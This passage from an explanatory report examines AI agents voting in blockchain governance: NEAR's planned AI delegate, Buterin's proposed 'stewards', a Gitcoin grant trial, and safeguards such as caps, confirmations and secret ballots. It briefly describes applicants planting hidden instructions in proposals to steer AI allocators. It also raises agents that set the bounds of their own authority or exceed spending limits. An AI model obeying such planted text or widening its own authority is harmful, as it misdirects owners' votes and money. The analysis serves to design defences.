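The first delegate would have voted according to the dashboard's evaluations of proposals, instead of representing each person individually. Those evaluations initially covered clarity, completeness, use of the right template, and fit with NEAR's mission and priorities, so anyone who delegated to it would have been endorsing those criteria. Personal versions were a possible later upgrade. According to the roadmap, the committee agent would only decide who makes decisions, but choosing the decision-makers can give an agent more power than casting a vote.

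The foundation's team did release the dashboard, which summarises proposals, screens drafts and answers questions. *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)* promised a preview of the delegate by the end of 2025, but the team then stopped adding features and worked on improving the existing ones. One tester found that the dashboard's chatbot would discuss Ukrainian history but gave only generic advice on how to submit a proposal to House of Stake.

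House of Stake's *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* still described AI delegates as under active development, with joint research due to start in January 2026. But Rettig has since left the foundation, as he announced in *Farewell and Thanks*. Neither House of Stake's mandate for April to December 2026 nor NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* for the year mentions AI delegates, so they seem to have become a lower priority. Laing had always expected that AI delegates would take years to gain most of the voting power, if they ever did.

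Demand may also be limited. Of the 425 addresses that had locked up tokens to vote, only 139 had delegated to another address. But people who lock up tokens to vote are probably keener than most to cast their own votes, so this is weak evidence about holders who never take part.

An agent with a vote in House of Stake could affect its owner's income. The Block's *NEAR governance approves proposal to cut token issuance ceiling to 1.6%* (2026) reports that in November token holders voted to cut the maximum rate at which NEAR issues new tokens from 2.5% a year to 1.6%. Most new tokens go to people who stake theirs, which means locking them up to help secure the network. Someone staking 1,000 tokens would eventually earn about 34 a year instead of 53, while the share of the total held by people who don't stake would shrink more slowly. An agent would need to know whether its owner stakes tokens,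 as well as the owner's general views on economic policy.

### Buterin's stewards and the secret ballot

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) use personal AI "stewards" to handle routine votes and refer important ones to their owners (Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). Buterin wants to save people's attention, but he rejects the idea of AI as the government. He writes that it "leads to slop when AI is weak" and is "doom-maximizing" once AI is strong (quoted in Traders Union, *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*).

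A few months earlier, Vitalik Buterin had called it a "bad idea" to let an AI allocate funding, because applicants would fill their proposals with hidden instructions to send them all the money (CryptoSlate, *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*). With personal agents there is no single central target, but one hidden instruction could still sway many agents that share a model.

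Buterin also wants to keep votes secret. According to a summary of the plan by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, a zero-knowledge proof would let someone prove they are entitled to vote without revealing who they are or how they voted. Secrecy would make it harder to bribe or threaten voters, and would stop small holders from copying large ones. Agents would process private data in secure environments that keep it off the public blockchain.

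BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that people should cast their own encrypted votes and use AI only for reading. BeTrueCore is an unbuilt project based partly on fringe ideas, but delegation does make secrecy harder. Whoever runs an agent may be able to see how it votes. People also need a record of their agent's votes to correct it, and they could show that record to a vote buyer. With a secret ballot, the buyer can't check whether the voter kept the bargain. The Stanford legislature removed that obstacle by enforcing deals in code.

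A platform could let people change their agent's vote in private until the deadline and count only the final version. A vote buyer could then not use a record of an earlier vote to confirm how the person's final vote was cast. This would not protect someone whose employer or relative controls their agent until voting closes.

### Limits on what an agent can commit a person to

One trial has involved real money. In a discussion transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *House of Stake* (2025), Rettig describes a funding round by Gitcoin, which gives grants to open-source projects. Gitcoin set aside part of the money for three AI agents to allocate. Each agent followed a policy document written for a different political faction in the community, so the agents represented factions rather than individuals. They reviewed all the proposals and drafted allocations, but human experts adjusted the drafts, so the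 agents' decisions were not final.

The table compares this with the other designs.

| Design | Status | Types of decision | Amount at stake | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford legislature | Ran, with play tokens | Three shareholder proposals | 100 tokens each, plus any earned | None |
| Gitcoin round | Ran, with real money | Grants | An earmarked part of the fund | Experts adjusted the result |
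| Agents for fund investors | Proposed | Shareholder proposals | Votes in proportion to the person's investment | Investors can correct the agent but need not approve its votes |
| NEAR's AI delegate | Planned, then absent from later plans | Draft let owners set powers issue by issue | A forum reply urged a cap on votes delegated to it | Draft included a human-only veto |
| Buterin's stewards | Proposed | Routine votes | – | Owners review key issues |

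If an agent may vote only on routine matters, someone has to decide which matters are routine. The NEAR vote changed a single technical setting, but according to the proposal's estimate, the change would prevent 66 million tokens from being issued over six years. An agent that classifies decisions itself can determine the limits of its own authority. It would be safer for the platform to classify each vote before it opens and let participants challenge the classification.

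Software can enforce a spending limit exactly, but the limit has to apply to the agent's running total. An agent limited only to €1,000 per vote could commit €20,000 in twenty votes. Spending limits also don't cover decisions that involve no spending, such as a change to the voting rules.

Human confirmation of agents' votes on major decisions works only if people read what they confirm, and users of coding agents approve nearly everything. If someone doesn't reply about a major decision, the platform should record an abstention rather than the agent's draft vote.

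House of Stake has further checks after the count. It expects its Security Council to veto proposals outside its mandate, and the council has to review the vote on new tokens. A 90-day grace period follows that review, and the change takes effect only when the operators of the network's computers adopt an upgrade. If agents had been voting, this delay would have given people time to discover that many of the agents had misread a proposal.

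If agents running on the same model cast 60% of the votes, a mistake they share can decide the result even if every agent stays within its owner's limits. The cap suggested on NEAR's forum would reduce that risk. A platform could also publish the share of votes that agents cast and, once that share passed a set level, require a majority among the votes that people had confirmed themselves.
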